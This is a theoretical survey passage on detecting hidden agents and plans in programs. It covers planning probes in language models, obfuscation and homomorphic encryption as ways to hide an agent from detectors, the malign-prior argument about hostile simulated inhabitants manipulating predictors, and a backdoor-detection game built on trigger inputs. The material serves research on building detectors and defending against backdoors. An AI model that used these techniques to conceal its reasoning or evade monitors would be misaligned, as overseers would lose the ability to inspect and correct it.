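Language models are closer to world models than game-playing networks are, because they are first trained to predict text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding a model's future words from its internal states doesn't show that it plans. A probe could predict the later outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and counting needs no plan. They say a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it to produce that word and also causes earlier words that prepare for it.

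In one test, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model planning to output "accountant" should continue with "an". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. They then looked for internal features that represented the planned word. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely when the model would have got it right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely when the model would have got it wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", the more common article. The models planned much less in rhyming couplets. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time but seldom shaped the second line to suit its last word.

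In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information probes can read from a model's internal state with the information the model uses. They gave 14 models from three families the first line of a couplet and examined the internal state at the line break. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme from that state. They then replaced the state with one from a line that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63% of completions, depending on the layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%, from only five pairs of lines). It had almost no effect in the other models, because they took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

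Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, components that copy information from one position in a text to another. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect, so a detector that tested heads one at a time would have found nothing. If each of the 19 layers they searched has 32 heads, there are about 680 billion ways to choose five. Ma and Rui avoided testing them all because they already knew which word mattered, so they could rank the heads by how strongly each connected the line break to the rhyming word.

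Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a map and a plan inside GPT-OSS-20B while it moved through walled grids presented as text. A small neural-network probe labelled about 75% of the cells correctly on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39% for a linear probe. Another probe predicted the model's first five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

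On average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map decoded from its internal state. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many errors come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But even an unrelated map would make some wrong moves look right, so the figure needs a comparison with chance. The causal evidence is also weak. Replacing the internal state at a single layer, in the positions the probes read, did not change the model's moves. Only replacing it at all layers at once had an effect, and only at certain positions in the text.

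### From trained networks to arbitrary programs

These experiments show that training can produce planning that nobody programmed, and that researchers can sometimes find and change it. But the researchers knew what to look for. In Sokoban, they knew the rules, and each square had its own place in the network. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) turns the Sokoban findings into a checklist. Some items are general, such as whether the internal plan covers several future steps and improves with further computation. Others, such as whether paths grow from boxes and targets, make sense only for this game, so a general detector would need a version of the checklist without them.

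The experiments also looked for the network's own plans, whereas a value learner has to find the plans of a person the network is modelling. *Finding Goals in the World Model* requires replacing that person's whole policy, which is a much larger change than redirecting a box along another route.

A failed search is weak evidence that there is no agent. Even in their small network, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Ma and Rui tested for planning at only a few positions in one kind of verse, so the models that failed their test may still plan elsewhere. More flexible probes might find more, but Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible map can find an algorithm that isn't there.

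These results are consistent with the undecidability proofs. Training is very unlikely to produce a network that searches for the solution to an equation before it starts to plan, so a detector that fails on such programs may still work well on trained networks. But five Sokoban networks with the same architecture and training method are a narrow sample even of trained networks. We can't use success on them to estimate how often a detector would fail on programs from another source, especially programs designed to evade it.

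## Hiding agents with obfuscation and homomorphic encryption

Cryptographers study two ways to make a program hard to read while it still does its job. Obfuscation rewrites the code, and homomorphic encryption scrambles the data it works on. Both make detection harder because telling the planner mouse from the lookup-table mouse requires examining how a program computes. The obfuscation papers are about protecting software and encryption keys, so their consequences for agent detectors are inferences from their definitions and theorems.

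### Black-box obfuscation

An obfuscator takes a program and returns another one that does the same thing. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the journal version of a 2001 paper, set three conditions for a good one. The new program must compute the same function, it must be at most polynomially longer and slower, and reading its code must be no more useful than running it. They call a program that meets the third condition a "virtual black box". For circuits, the condition is that for every efficient algorithm A there is an efficient algorithm S such that, for every circuit C of size n,

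Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] and Pr[S^C(n) = 1] differ by at most α(n)

Here O(C) is the obfuscated circuit. A reads the code of O(C) and outputs 0 or 1. S is given n and can run C on any inputs it chooses, but it has no access to the code. The function α is negligible, which means that for every polynomial p, such as n or n², α(n) is smaller than 1/p(n) once n is large enough.

A detector that answers yes or no can serve as A. If this kind of obfuscation worked for every program, reading obfuscated code would not help an efficient detector. The detector could not tell the obfuscated planner from the obfuscated lookup table, because the two behave identically.

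But no obfuscator can do this for every program. The proof uses the fact that somebody who has a program's code can give that code to another program as input. Choose two random strings of k bits, a password and a reply, and write three programs:

- Lock returns the reply if its input is the password, and k zeros otherwise.
- Dud always returns k zeros.
- Tester takes the code of a program as input, runs it on the password for a limited time, and returns 1 if it gives the reply and 0 if it doesn't.

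Anyone who has the code of Tester and of either Lock or Dud can tell which one it is by running Tester on it. Tester returns 1 for Lock and 0 for Dud, unless the reply is all zeros. Obfuscating the programs makes no difference, because the obfuscated versions compute the same functions as the originals. Someone who can only run the programs has to guess the password or the reply. If k is 128, a billion guesses at the password succeed with probability about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

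This rules out obfuscators that protect two programs at once. To rule out obfuscators for single programs, Barak and colleagues join Tester to Lock or Dud and add an input bit that selects which half to run. Circuits need another step because their inputs have a fixed length, so half of the joined circuit can't take the whole circuit as input. The circuit version of Tester therefore gives out the password in encrypted form and lets the user run the other half on it, one gate at a time, without decrypting anything. The encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But an efficient black-box obfuscator for all circuits could be used to build one-way functions, so no such obfuscator can exist, whether or not one-way functions do.

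The same proof works if Lock is a corridor program whose mouse wakes when the observer enters the password, and Dud is one whose mouse never wakes. A detector that has Tester's code can then answer a behavioural question that it could not answer by running the programs.

The theorem helps less with structural criteria. Barak and colleagues strengthen it by constructing a family of programs whose original source code anyone can recover from any equivalent program, however scrambled. But the recovery procedure returns the same source for every program that computes the same function, so it can't show whether the scrambled program planned its moves or looked them up.

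The failure extends beyond these contrived programs. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) shows that black-box obfuscation is impossible for many natural families of programs when the attacker has some additional information, provided that a weaker kind, called indistinguishability obfuscation, exists for all circuits. These families include every family of pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

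### A scaled-down Rice's theorem

Barak and colleagues conjecture a version of Rice's theorem for circuits, in which any behavioural property that an efficient algorithm can decide from a circuit's code can also be decided by an efficient algorithm that only runs the circuit on inputs of its choice. A direct translation of Rice's theorem, that no efficient algorithm can decide any non-trivial behavioural property of circuits, would be false, because anyone can check "returns 0 on the input 0" by running the circuit once.

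If the conjecture is true, reading a circuit's code doesn't help a behavioural detector. Suppose the detector must determine whether the mouse reacts to exactly one of 2⁵⁰ sequences of actions or to none. No efficient detector can do this by running the program, so by the conjecture none could do it for every circuit by reading the code either.

Barak and colleagues could not prove or disprove this. Assuming that one-way functions exist, they did disprove a more general version, in which the detector comes with a guarantee about the program, for example that it belongs to a particular family. Their counterexample is the family whose source code anyone can recover. The source contains a string of bits that looks random to anyone who only runs the program, so someone who reads the code can easily answer a question about the first bit that is hard for everybody else. Reading the code may therefore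 help detection a lot when we know where the programs come from.

They also looked for hints in computability theory, where Rice's original theorem holds. Of three ways to add a promise to that theorem, only one gives a true statement. Even a proof of their conjecture would not cover "runs a planner", because that is a structural property.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Since black-box obfuscation is impossible in general, Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker condition. An indistinguishability obfuscator has to satisfy it only for pairs of circuits C₁ and C₂ that compute the same function and have the same size n. For every efficient algorithm A,

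Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] and Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1] differ by at most α(n)

where α is again negligible. Somebody who reads the obfuscated code may learn a lot from it, but not which of the two circuits it came from.

In 2013, Sanjam Garg and colleagues published a candidate for such an obfuscator that handles all circuits, but its security was uncertain. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), Jain, Lin and Sahai based a construction on more established assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, though nobody has proved these assumptions. Speed is also a problem. *Visions in Theoretical Computer Science* (2021), a report on a 2020 workshop, lists obfuscation that is both provably secure and practically efficient as a goal for future research.

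Suppose such an obfuscator exists. We can write the planner mouse and the lookup-table mouse as circuits for a fixed number of moves, and add useless gates to the smaller one until they are the same size. The circuits compute the same function, so the definition applies to them, with the detector as A. If the detector reports an agent in 90% of obfuscated planners, it also reports one in almost exactly 90% of obfuscated lookup tables. The share of planners it misses and the share of tables it wrongly flags add up to about 100%, which is no better than guessing at random without looking at the program.

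This holds even if the detector has both original circuits and knows how the obfuscator works, since only the obfuscator's random choices are secret. Comparing lengths doesn't help, because both circuits are equally long. But the definition only describes what happens as circuits grow, so it guarantees nothing for a corridor with five cells unless somebody pads the circuits to a much larger size.

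Barak and colleagues also prove that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is, in a sense, as good as any other obfuscator. If some obfuscator, even an extremely slow one, makes two circuits hard to tell apart, the efficient one does too once the circuits have enough padding. This holds even for circuits that compute different functions.

Barak and colleagues define, but do not construct, a differing-inputs obfuscator, which would give an explicit guarantee for such circuits. Anyone who can tell two obfuscated circuits apart can also find an input on which the originals differ. Consider a corridor program that wakes its mouse only if the observer enters a 128-bit password, and another in which the mouse never wakes. If nobody can find the password from the two originals, nobody can tell their obfuscated forms apart.

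### Whether obfuscation hides the agent or destroys it

A detector that gives the same answer for two programs is wrong about exactly one of them only if one runs an agent and the other doesn't. The original planner runs an agent, but the obfuscator produces a different program and may have removed the agent.

Barak and colleagues describe an obfuscator that searches all circuits of the same size as its input, in alphabetical order, and returns the first one that computes the same function. This takes far too long to be practical, but it meets the definition of indistinguishability perfectly, because equivalent circuits of the same size have identical obfuscated forms. Given a planner and an equivalent lookup table of the same size, it might return a lookup table for both, which removes the agent from the planner, or a planner for both, which replaces the table with an agent. In either case,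 a detector is not wrong to give both obfuscated programs the same answer, because they are the same circuit.

An efficient obfuscator doesn't search for a standard form, so the obfuscated planner might still plan. But any efficient algorithm that checks a criterion for agents is one of the algorithms A in the definition, so it must give almost the same results for obfuscated planners as for obfuscated tables. Somebody who believes that only the obfuscated planner contains an agent therefore needs a criterion that no efficient algorithm can check. One such criterion could be whether there is some short map from the circuit's values to a planner's states.

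The plausibility of the reply depends on what the agent contributes to the output. Suppose one program simulates a person for a thousand steps, discards the result and prints 0, while another does an equal amount of useless arithmetic and prints 0. The two programs compute the same function and can be the same size, however complicated the person is. But since the person has no effect on the output, the definition doesn't require the obfuscator to preserve any part of the simulation.

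When an agent's choices determine the output, the agent is harder to remove, and an agent-free equivalent of the same size is harder to find. With five possible cheese positions at each step, a full lookup table for 30 steps needs about 10²¹ rows, and we would have to pad the planner to that length before the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation applied to the two programs. A short rule that imitates the planner would avoid the padding, but nobody knows of such a rule for imitating a person. Indistinguishability obfuscation therefore limits which programs detectors can distinguish, but it doesn't show that they have missed an agent.

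### Computing on encrypted data

Ordinary encryption protects a message on its way to someone who has the key. American Scientist (2012) describes homomorphic encryption as a tool for people who don't trust the recipient either. A company can run a calculation on a customer's encrypted data and return an encrypted result without being able to read either. In their impossibility proof, Barak and colleagues write the required operation as

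Hom(c, d, ⊙) = Enc(Dec(c) ⊙ Dec(d))

where c and d are two encrypted bits, or ciphertexts, and ⊙ is an operation such as "and". Enc encrypts and Dec decrypts. The result has to be an encryption of the right answer, but in homomorphic encryption the person doing the calculation gets it without using the key.

Suppose the secret key is 101. To encrypt a bit, add a small random even number and a random multiple of 101 to it. To decrypt, divide by 101. The bit is 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose also that the corridor has only two cells, 0 and 1, and that the mouse moves to the other cell if the cheese is there and there is no cat.

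| Quantity | Ciphertext | Remainder | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse's cell | 512 | 7 | 1 |
| Cheese's cell | 711 | 4 | 0 |
| Is there no cat? | 407 | 3 | 1 |
| Are the cells different? (512 + 711) | 1,223 | 11 | 1 |
| Does the mouse move? (1,223 × 407) | 497,761 | 33 | 1 |

Adding ciphertexts tests whether two bits differ, and multiplying them computes "and". The computer works out that the mouse should move without decrypting the positions of the mouse and the cheese. A key of 101 is far too small to be secure, and the method soon gives wrong answers. If the computer multiplies the last number by 1,223 again, the answer should still be 1, but the product of the small remainders is 363. Dividing that by 101 leaves a remainder of 60, which decrypts to 0.

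When Barak and colleagues wrote their paper, it was a long-standing open problem whether anyone could do arbitrary computations on encrypted data. Craig Gentry solved it in 2009 with a method that keeps errors in the encrypted data under control, so the computation can continue for as long as necessary. *Decentralized FHE Computer* calls this fully homomorphic encryption and reports that it is becoming more practical.

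In the example, anyone can see that the computer adds two numbers and multiplies the result by a third, so the encryption hides the positions but not the mouse's rule. A detector could likewise recognise a planner from its pattern of operations. To hide the rule as well, somebody can encrypt the mouse's code and have the computer run an interpreter on it. The detector then examines the same interpreter whatever the encrypted code does.

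Suppose one ciphertext contains the planner and another contains a program that only counts, padded to the same length, and the interpreter runs each for the same number of steps. If the encryption is secure, no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish encryptions of two equally long messages with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Running the interpreter doesn't help, because its steps are themselves an efficient computation on the ciphertext. This holds even if the planner and the counter compute different functions.

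Encryption is also more likely than obfuscation to have preserved the planner. Each step of the original computation has a corresponding step on ciphertexts, in the same order and with the same dependencies. Somebody with the key could stop the run at any point and read the three distances that the mouse is comparing. If they replaced the ciphertext for the cheese's position with one for another cell, the encrypted distances and the move would change accordingly. The distances also have separate places in memory, as Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata require. The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't guarantee any of these properties.

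The interpretation that decrypts the memory is short and fast. Apart from the key, it needs only a decryption routine, which doesn't compute any of the mouse's decisions. Somebody could still object that the agent exists only under this interpretation, but it passes limits on length and computing time that rule out arbitrary maps.

A different key is unlikely to reveal a different agent if wrong keys produce what look like random bits. A given wrong key then has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing any particular 1,000-bit record, and even with 2¹²⁸ keys, the chance that one of them does is only about 2⁻⁸⁷². But if the key can be as long as the message, we can choose a key that decrypts a given ciphertext to any message of the same length, so we can again find any agent in any sequence of states.

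### Where the key is

Whether a detector can find an encrypted agent depends mostly on where the key is. No general theorem covers this, so the analysis here is an argument from the definitions.

An environment program has to return observations. If an encrypted mouse eats cheese in an unencrypted corridor, the program must decrypt the mouse's moves, so it needs the key while it runs. The detector can try every stretch of 128 bits in memory as the key, so it doesn't have to recognise it. A memory of a million bits has 999,873 such stretches. Trying them all at each of a thousand steps takes about a billion trials, or about 12 days at a millisecond each.

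This search fails if the program scatters the key's bits around its memory or builds the key into an obfuscated decryption routine. Barak and colleagues discuss publishing an obfuscated program that contains a secret key, and they prove that obfuscation can't guarantee black-box security for every such program. Their proof doesn't imply that a detector can extract the key from a given program.

Even if the detector can't find the key, the mouse's moves in the corridor remain visible. Criteria such as Kosoy's g or the comparison of agents and devices use only behaviour, so they give the mouse the same score as before. Encryption can hide how an agent chooses its actions, but not their effects on the unencrypted world. To hide those effects, the encrypted part must also contain the cheese and the corridor.

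A program that never decrypts anything doesn't need the key. Somebody could encrypt a whole corridor, including the mouse in it, write the ciphertext into the program as data and delete the key. The program can then run the encrypted corridor indefinitely. The program's unencrypted observations can't depend on the mouse's decisions, although it could display the ciphertexts.

Storing the ciphertext in full makes the program much longer. Suppose the mouse and its corridor take 2,000 bits and each encrypted bit takes 1,000, so the ciphertext is two million bits long. A shorter program could store the original 2,000 bits, a 128-bit key, a 128-bit seed for generating random-looking numbers and an encryption routine of perhaps 5,000 bits. It would produce the same ciphertext, erase the key and continue running. This program takes about 7,300 bits, so a simplicity prior gives it about 2^1,990,000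 times as much weight as the program that stores the ciphertext.

A learner with a simplicity prior would therefore strongly favour the version with the key in its code, where a detector can find it by examining the first few steps. This advantage disappears if whoever made the ciphertext used truly random numbers throughout, because then no short program produces it. It also disappears if the detector has only a copy of the memory from after the program erased the key.

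Alternatively, the observer may keep the key, send encrypted cheese positions, and decrypt the mouse's answers. The program never contains the key, and its observations look random to anyone else. In that case, a value learner should ask the observer for the key. The program could instead wait until the observer's actions include the key before showing the mouse's moves. A detector without the key would then have to guess which actions to try.

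Without any of this information, a detector can try all 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion keys per second, this takes about 10²² years. The search is intractable, but it always ends, so encryption doesn't make detection undecidable like the halting problem. If the detector can check quickly whether a given key reveals an agent, then deciding whether any key of a given length does so is an NP problem, because the right key is a short certificate. If P equals NP, then efficient detectors for these agents exist.

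### An encrypted mind without a key

Jessica Taylor (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that deleting the key doesn't remove a mind from an encrypted computation. Her argument starts from a thought experiment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and assumes that a program on an ordinary digital computer can be conscious. It continues in three steps:

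1. If somebody encrypts the program and keeps the key beside the computer, the program is still conscious. The encryption works like a virtual machine, an additional layer of software between a program and the hardware. Decrypting the output gives the same results as before, and it would be strange to get the results of conscious work when no conscious work had happened.
2. Moving the key one centimetre further away makes no difference. Repeating this can take the key as far as a light-year away.
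3. Destroying the distant key makes no difference either. Otherwise a mind would depend on an event that it could not observe and that had no effect on its behaviour.

Taylor then concludes that no efficient procedure can derive the minds in the world from its physical state. The encrypted mind may know the key, or the solution to a hard problem, while someone who knows the position of every particle can't work out either in a reasonable time. She sees three possibilities. Minds may contain facts that nobody could efficiently derive even from a complete description of reality. Reality may have more computing power than physics does. Or reality may contain more information than physics describes. She finds the first least intuitive, and the other two contradict strict physicalism, the view that physical facts are all there is.

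The second and third steps are easier to accept for agents than for consciousness. One commenter suggested leaving consciousness out and considering a simulated robot that has sensors and reasons about what they detect. The program performs the same steps on ciphertexts wherever the key is, so a criterion that depends only on those steps must give the same verdict. But a criterion that limits the length of the interpretation is slightly sensitive to the key's location. If the key is in memory, the interpretation can refer to it by an address of perhaps 20 bits; otherwise it has to include all 128 bits of the key. The verdict changes only if the limit falls between the lengths of the two interpretations.

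Several commenters rejected the conclusion about physics. One saw no reason why knowing the physical state of a brain should let someone compute its contents efficiently. Another compared the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The state of the air and the light determines what the rainbow looks like to an observer, even if working that out from the particles is extremely difficult. On this view, Taylor mistakes a limit on what outsiders can compute for a gap in what physics determines. She replied that it isn't clear that rainbows are hard to compute in the relevant sense, and that any explanation should cover both cases. The objection seems right for agent detection. The encrypted bits and the rule for processing them are part of the program, and together they determine what the key would reveal, so the detector lacks only the computing power to find it.

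Another commenter pointed out that an observer can compute on encrypted data without being able to read it, and so could encrypt a copy of itself under the same key to examine the mind from inside. A detector with the public part of the key, which allows encryption but not decryption, could likewise run its own code on the encrypted memory and get the correct answer. But the answer would also be encrypted, so nobody outside could read it. The commenter later doubted whether the information needed to run an encrypted program is always enough to encrypt new data.

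Taylor also considers whether the key could be found in the past. Somebody must have generated it, so a complete history of the universe would contain it even if no trace remains in the present. But she thinks a mind's present state can't depend directly on the distant past, and she adds that the ciphertext could in principle have arisen by chance. A detector that runs an environment program from the beginning has the program's full history, so deleting the key during the run doesn't hide the agent from the detector.

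### Whether the universe runs an encrypted program

Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform is designed to find programs whose output makes a difference to the physical world. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that, on the underlying view, existence depends on whether a computation is instantiated "anywhere in the universe in any way". This suggests that encrypted programs count, but the definition gives a more complicated answer when applied to a lamp.

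Suppose program P outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp shows the output in encrypted form. A secret bit determines whether "on" means 1 or 0. If the hypothesis about the world specifies the secret bit, the state of the lamp depends on P's output, and the universe runs P even if no one in it can decrypt the lamp.

If the secret bit is random and has left no trace, the lamp is on half the time whatever P's output is, so it gives no evidence about the output and the transform can't establish that P runs. If a second lamp shows the secret bit, the two lamps differ when P's output is 1 and match when it is 0. Together they reveal the output, so the transform can again establish that P runs. The second lamp could be a light-year away, since the transform ignores distance. This agrees with Taylor's second step.

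The lamp with no trace of the key seems to contradict her third step only because its key is as long as its message. Suppose instead that the world contains one of two 1,000-bit records, chosen by P's output and encrypted with a random 128-bit key that no longer exists. Each record has at most 2¹²⁸ possible ciphertexts. If these are scattered like random strings among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones, the chance that the two sets share any ciphertext is at most 2⁻⁷⁴⁴. The ciphertext therefore almost certainly determines P's output. No efficient algorithm could find that output, but the transform still counts P as running because it compares probability distributions without limiting the computation needed to tell them apart.

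This assumes that the hypothesis links P's output to the ciphertext. A learner that can't break the encryption may instead settle on a hypothesis in which the ciphertext is a fixed list of bits that doesn't depend on P's output. Under that hypothesis, the original transform leaves open whether P runs, while Ogren's conservative version classifies P as not running. To get the right answer, the learner has to find the hypothesis that links the ciphertext to P, which may be as hard as finding the key.

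## Misleading programs and how to test a detector

A detector can also fail on programs that involve no cryptography. Its criterion may fit an ordinary program badly, or the program's builder, or even an inhabitant of the world the program computes, may have deliberately misled the detector.

### Thermostats, chess programs and scattered agents

A thermostat that switches a heater on or off once a minute makes 1,440 choices a day. If no other series of choices would keep the room as close to 20 degrees, Kosoy's g is 1,440 bits, with coin tosses as the baseline. If the goal takes 50 bits to describe, the thermostat scores 1,390. For a chess program that chooses among 30 moves at each of 40 turns, g can reach 196 bits per game, and "checkmate the opponent" is also a short goal. A person's goals may take thousands of bits to describe, and people pursue them erratically. *Finding Goals in the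 World Model* warns that people may even score very low on the goals they would endorse.

Using a simplicity prior as the baseline removes most of these scores, because the thermostat's rule and a brute-force chess search are both short programs. If the baseline contains only fast policies, the chess program scores highly again.

A detector used for safety may be right to report a chess program, but a value learner needs to find the particular agent whose values it is meant to learn. *Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests giving more weight to goals as g rises, then less beyond some point, because people are capable but imperfect. This requires knowing roughly where that point lies. A commenter suggested considering only agents that are active in the world model while the machine talks to its operator. This would exclude most chess programs and thermostats, but not other people in the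 room or the machine's model of itself.

A detector can also miss agents that nobody tried to hide. Suppose three separately written planners vote on each of the mouse's moves. If the detector replaces one planner with random moves, the other two outvote it and the mouse still reaches the cheese. The mouse does equally well with any replacement, so g is zero for each planner. The detector has to replace at least two planners at once, and a program with 100 modules has 4,950 pairs to try.

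An agent that is rarely active is easy to miss by sampling. If a mouse wakes for one random step in a million, a detector that examines 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance would require about three million steps. The result also depends on when the comparison starts. If the mouse is about to fall into a trap whatever it does, all policies are equally good and g is again zero. Starting from the beginning of the agent's life would avoid this, but that moment may be hard to identify.

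### Hostile worlds in the simplicity prior

A detector that searches a simplicity-weighted mixture of programs may find agents who want it to find them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an argument to this effect in a 2016 blog post, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives a fuller version:

1. A short program can compute a whole universe with simple laws. Xu estimates that the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a rule for which cell to print would take about 16 bytes. He considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range.
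2. Intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes and gradually take control of them.
3. They discover that their laws are simple, infer that their universe contributes to the simplicity prior, and work out which cells a short program would print.
4. They simulate other universes, look for somebody who is about to base an important decision on the prior, and make their cells match that person's observations.
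5. Their program gains weight because it predicts well. At a moment that matters to them, they change the prediction.

Such a program doesn't have to be longer than an honest one. Its inhabitants decide for themselves to start deceiving, so the program doesn't need an instruction for it.

The argument depends on the length of the rest of the program. An honest program must pick out one camera from everywhere in its universe, including the insides of stars, while the inhabitants of a hostile universe can ignore every place where nobody makes decisions. Suppose the honest program uses 400 bits for its universe and 300 for the camera. If the hostile program uses 128 bits for its universe and 560 for the inhabitants' choice of whom to imitate, it is 12 bits shorter and gets about 4,100 times the weight. If their choice takes 590 bits instead, the honest program gets about 262,000 times the weight.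 These two cases differ by 30 bits, and Xu's guesses imply that the inhabitants save 30 to 40 bits by ignoring people who can't give them useful influence.

The detector is right to report these inhabitants, since they are agents, but a value learner might then adopt their goals or mistake one of them for its user. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a similar danger for trained predictors. If a predictor gives enough weight to the hypothesis that simulated cameras produce its data, a hostile AI could influence its predictions by running many simulations of such cameras.

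One objection is that the inhabitants can't observe what their program prints. For every program that prints a certain cell, there is another of similar length that prints the opposite value or a different cell. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* replies that the inhabitants could study civilisations that use the prior, list the ways of reading output from their own world, and use those they can influence with few resources.

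Another objection, made in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that no algorithm can compute the universal prior, so inhabitants of a computable world can only simulate people who use a practical approximation of it. Such an approximation would probably favour fast programs, and a program that must first simulate the evolution of life is very slow. A commenter replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation. For example, an expert on a panel of ten can guess how to win a government's trust without building a copy of the government. The original poster answered that a small error in an approximation can matter a great deal, just as a thin layer of air around an aeroplane's wing has a large effect on its flight.

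The inhabitants of different universes might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that one simple universe may dominate, or that if a hundred are equally influential, the inhabitants of each could act with a probability of 1%.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed. Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that the predictor is part of the world it predicts, so it may give too little probability to the predictor being inside a robot. But the argument requires a hostile universe that is simple, evolves life fairly quickly, has vast computing power and contains beings who care about other universes. The hypothesis of such a universe also loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. The post's guess is that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. David Matolcsi's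 *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* treats Solomonoff's method as inessential and offers a more general argument about how somebody could manipulate a predictor.

The objection about speed seems to be the strongest one for a detector that anyone could run. A program limited to a billion steps can't simulate the evolution of a civilisation. But it could still contain a compact agent, and the limit also excludes any program that simulates our own universe from the beginning.

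### Filtering out hostile hypotheses

Kosoy's PreDCA includes a defence against hostile universes that might be simulating the AI. The simulators are precursors, since they could have prevented the AI from running by not starting the simulation. The AI classifies each precursor as benign, malign or irrelevant, discards every hypothesis that contains a malign one, and follows the goals of the humans in the remaining hypotheses.

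Suppose honest hypotheses have 60% of the weight, hostile ones that the classifier recognises have 30%, and hostile ones that it misses have 10%. After the AI discards the recognised ones and rescales the rest, honest hypotheses have about 86% of the weight. The total hostile share has fallen from 40% to about 14%, but the share of the hostile hypotheses that the classifier missed has risen from 10% to about 14%.

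The classifier must also avoid false alarms, because a single one is enough to discard the true hypothesis. The precursors may include every human who ever lived, roughly 100 billion people. If the classifier wrongly labels one in a billion of them malign, and its errors are independent, it will make about 100 such errors and almost certainly discard the true hypothesis. A less strict rule might tolerate a few alarms, but it could then miss a hostile universe with only a few simulators.

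Kosoy has no concrete plan for the classifier and expects it to require knowledge from outside computer science. She also suggests that the filter may be unnecessary, because a simulation that could fool the AI forever would have to include a detailed simulation of the AI's user. The user should then find the same hypothesis plausible, so the two should come to agree about the world and about whom the AI serves. This is a conjecture, and proving it may require assuming that the AI and the user already have similar goals, which is what the method is supposed to achieve.

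A reader pointed out that a hostile agent could also arise in the procedure that searches for hypotheses, if that procedure uses complicated shortcuts. The filter examines only the hypotheses, so it would miss such an agent. Kosoy replied that she would use a search algorithm with a mathematical guarantee, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it finds the right hypothesis.

### The backdoor game

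Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study detection against an adversary as a game. A backdoor is a change that makes a program behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger. Each program computes a function that gives 0 or 1 for every n-bit input, and all the functions come from a known class F. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a function f from F.
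2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but the probability that it differs on a randomly drawn input must be at most ε.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to decide which. The defender can read the function's full description.

For example, f could be a corridor program whose mouse never wakes, and f* could be a version in which one sequence of cheese positions wakes the mouse.

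The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could pick an f that gives 1 only on x* and an f* that gives 1 only on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would receive a function that gives 1 on a single input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which case it was.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of F, written d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, d is 1 if F consists of the rules "answer 1 if the cheese is in cell k or further right", one for each k. For a single cell, some rule answers 0 and another answers 1, but for two cells, no rule answers 1 on the left one and 0 on the right one.

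Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that no defender can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. Guessing wins half the time, so if either formula gives less than ½, the bound is ½. With d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the best defender wins between 99.85% and 99.995% of games. With d = 100 and ε = 1/100, no defender can guarantee more than 50.5%.

In the winning method, the defender learns a new copy of the function by running the program on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, or 200,000 in the first example. The defender uses the results to predict the output on the suspicious input. Each set of random inputs has at least a four in five chance of containing none on which f and f* differ. The defender repeats the prediction with new sets and reports a backdoor if most predictions disagree with the program's actual output.

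This method takes exponential time in general, but it is efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in F from examples. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing on circuits of polynomial size. The attacker obfuscates a circuit whose outputs look random and reverses the circuit's output only on the trigger. A defender with unlimited time would still almost always win, because d grows only polynomially with n, while the attacker changes the output on one of 2ⁿ inputs.

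Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to follow the suspicious input to its leaf and measure the leaf's depth. For trees with at most s leaves and an error probability of δ, the rule is to report a backdoor if

2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s

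With s = 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, the defender reports any leaf at depth 17 or more. The guarantee holds if ε is below δ²/s², which is 10⁻¹⁰ in this case.

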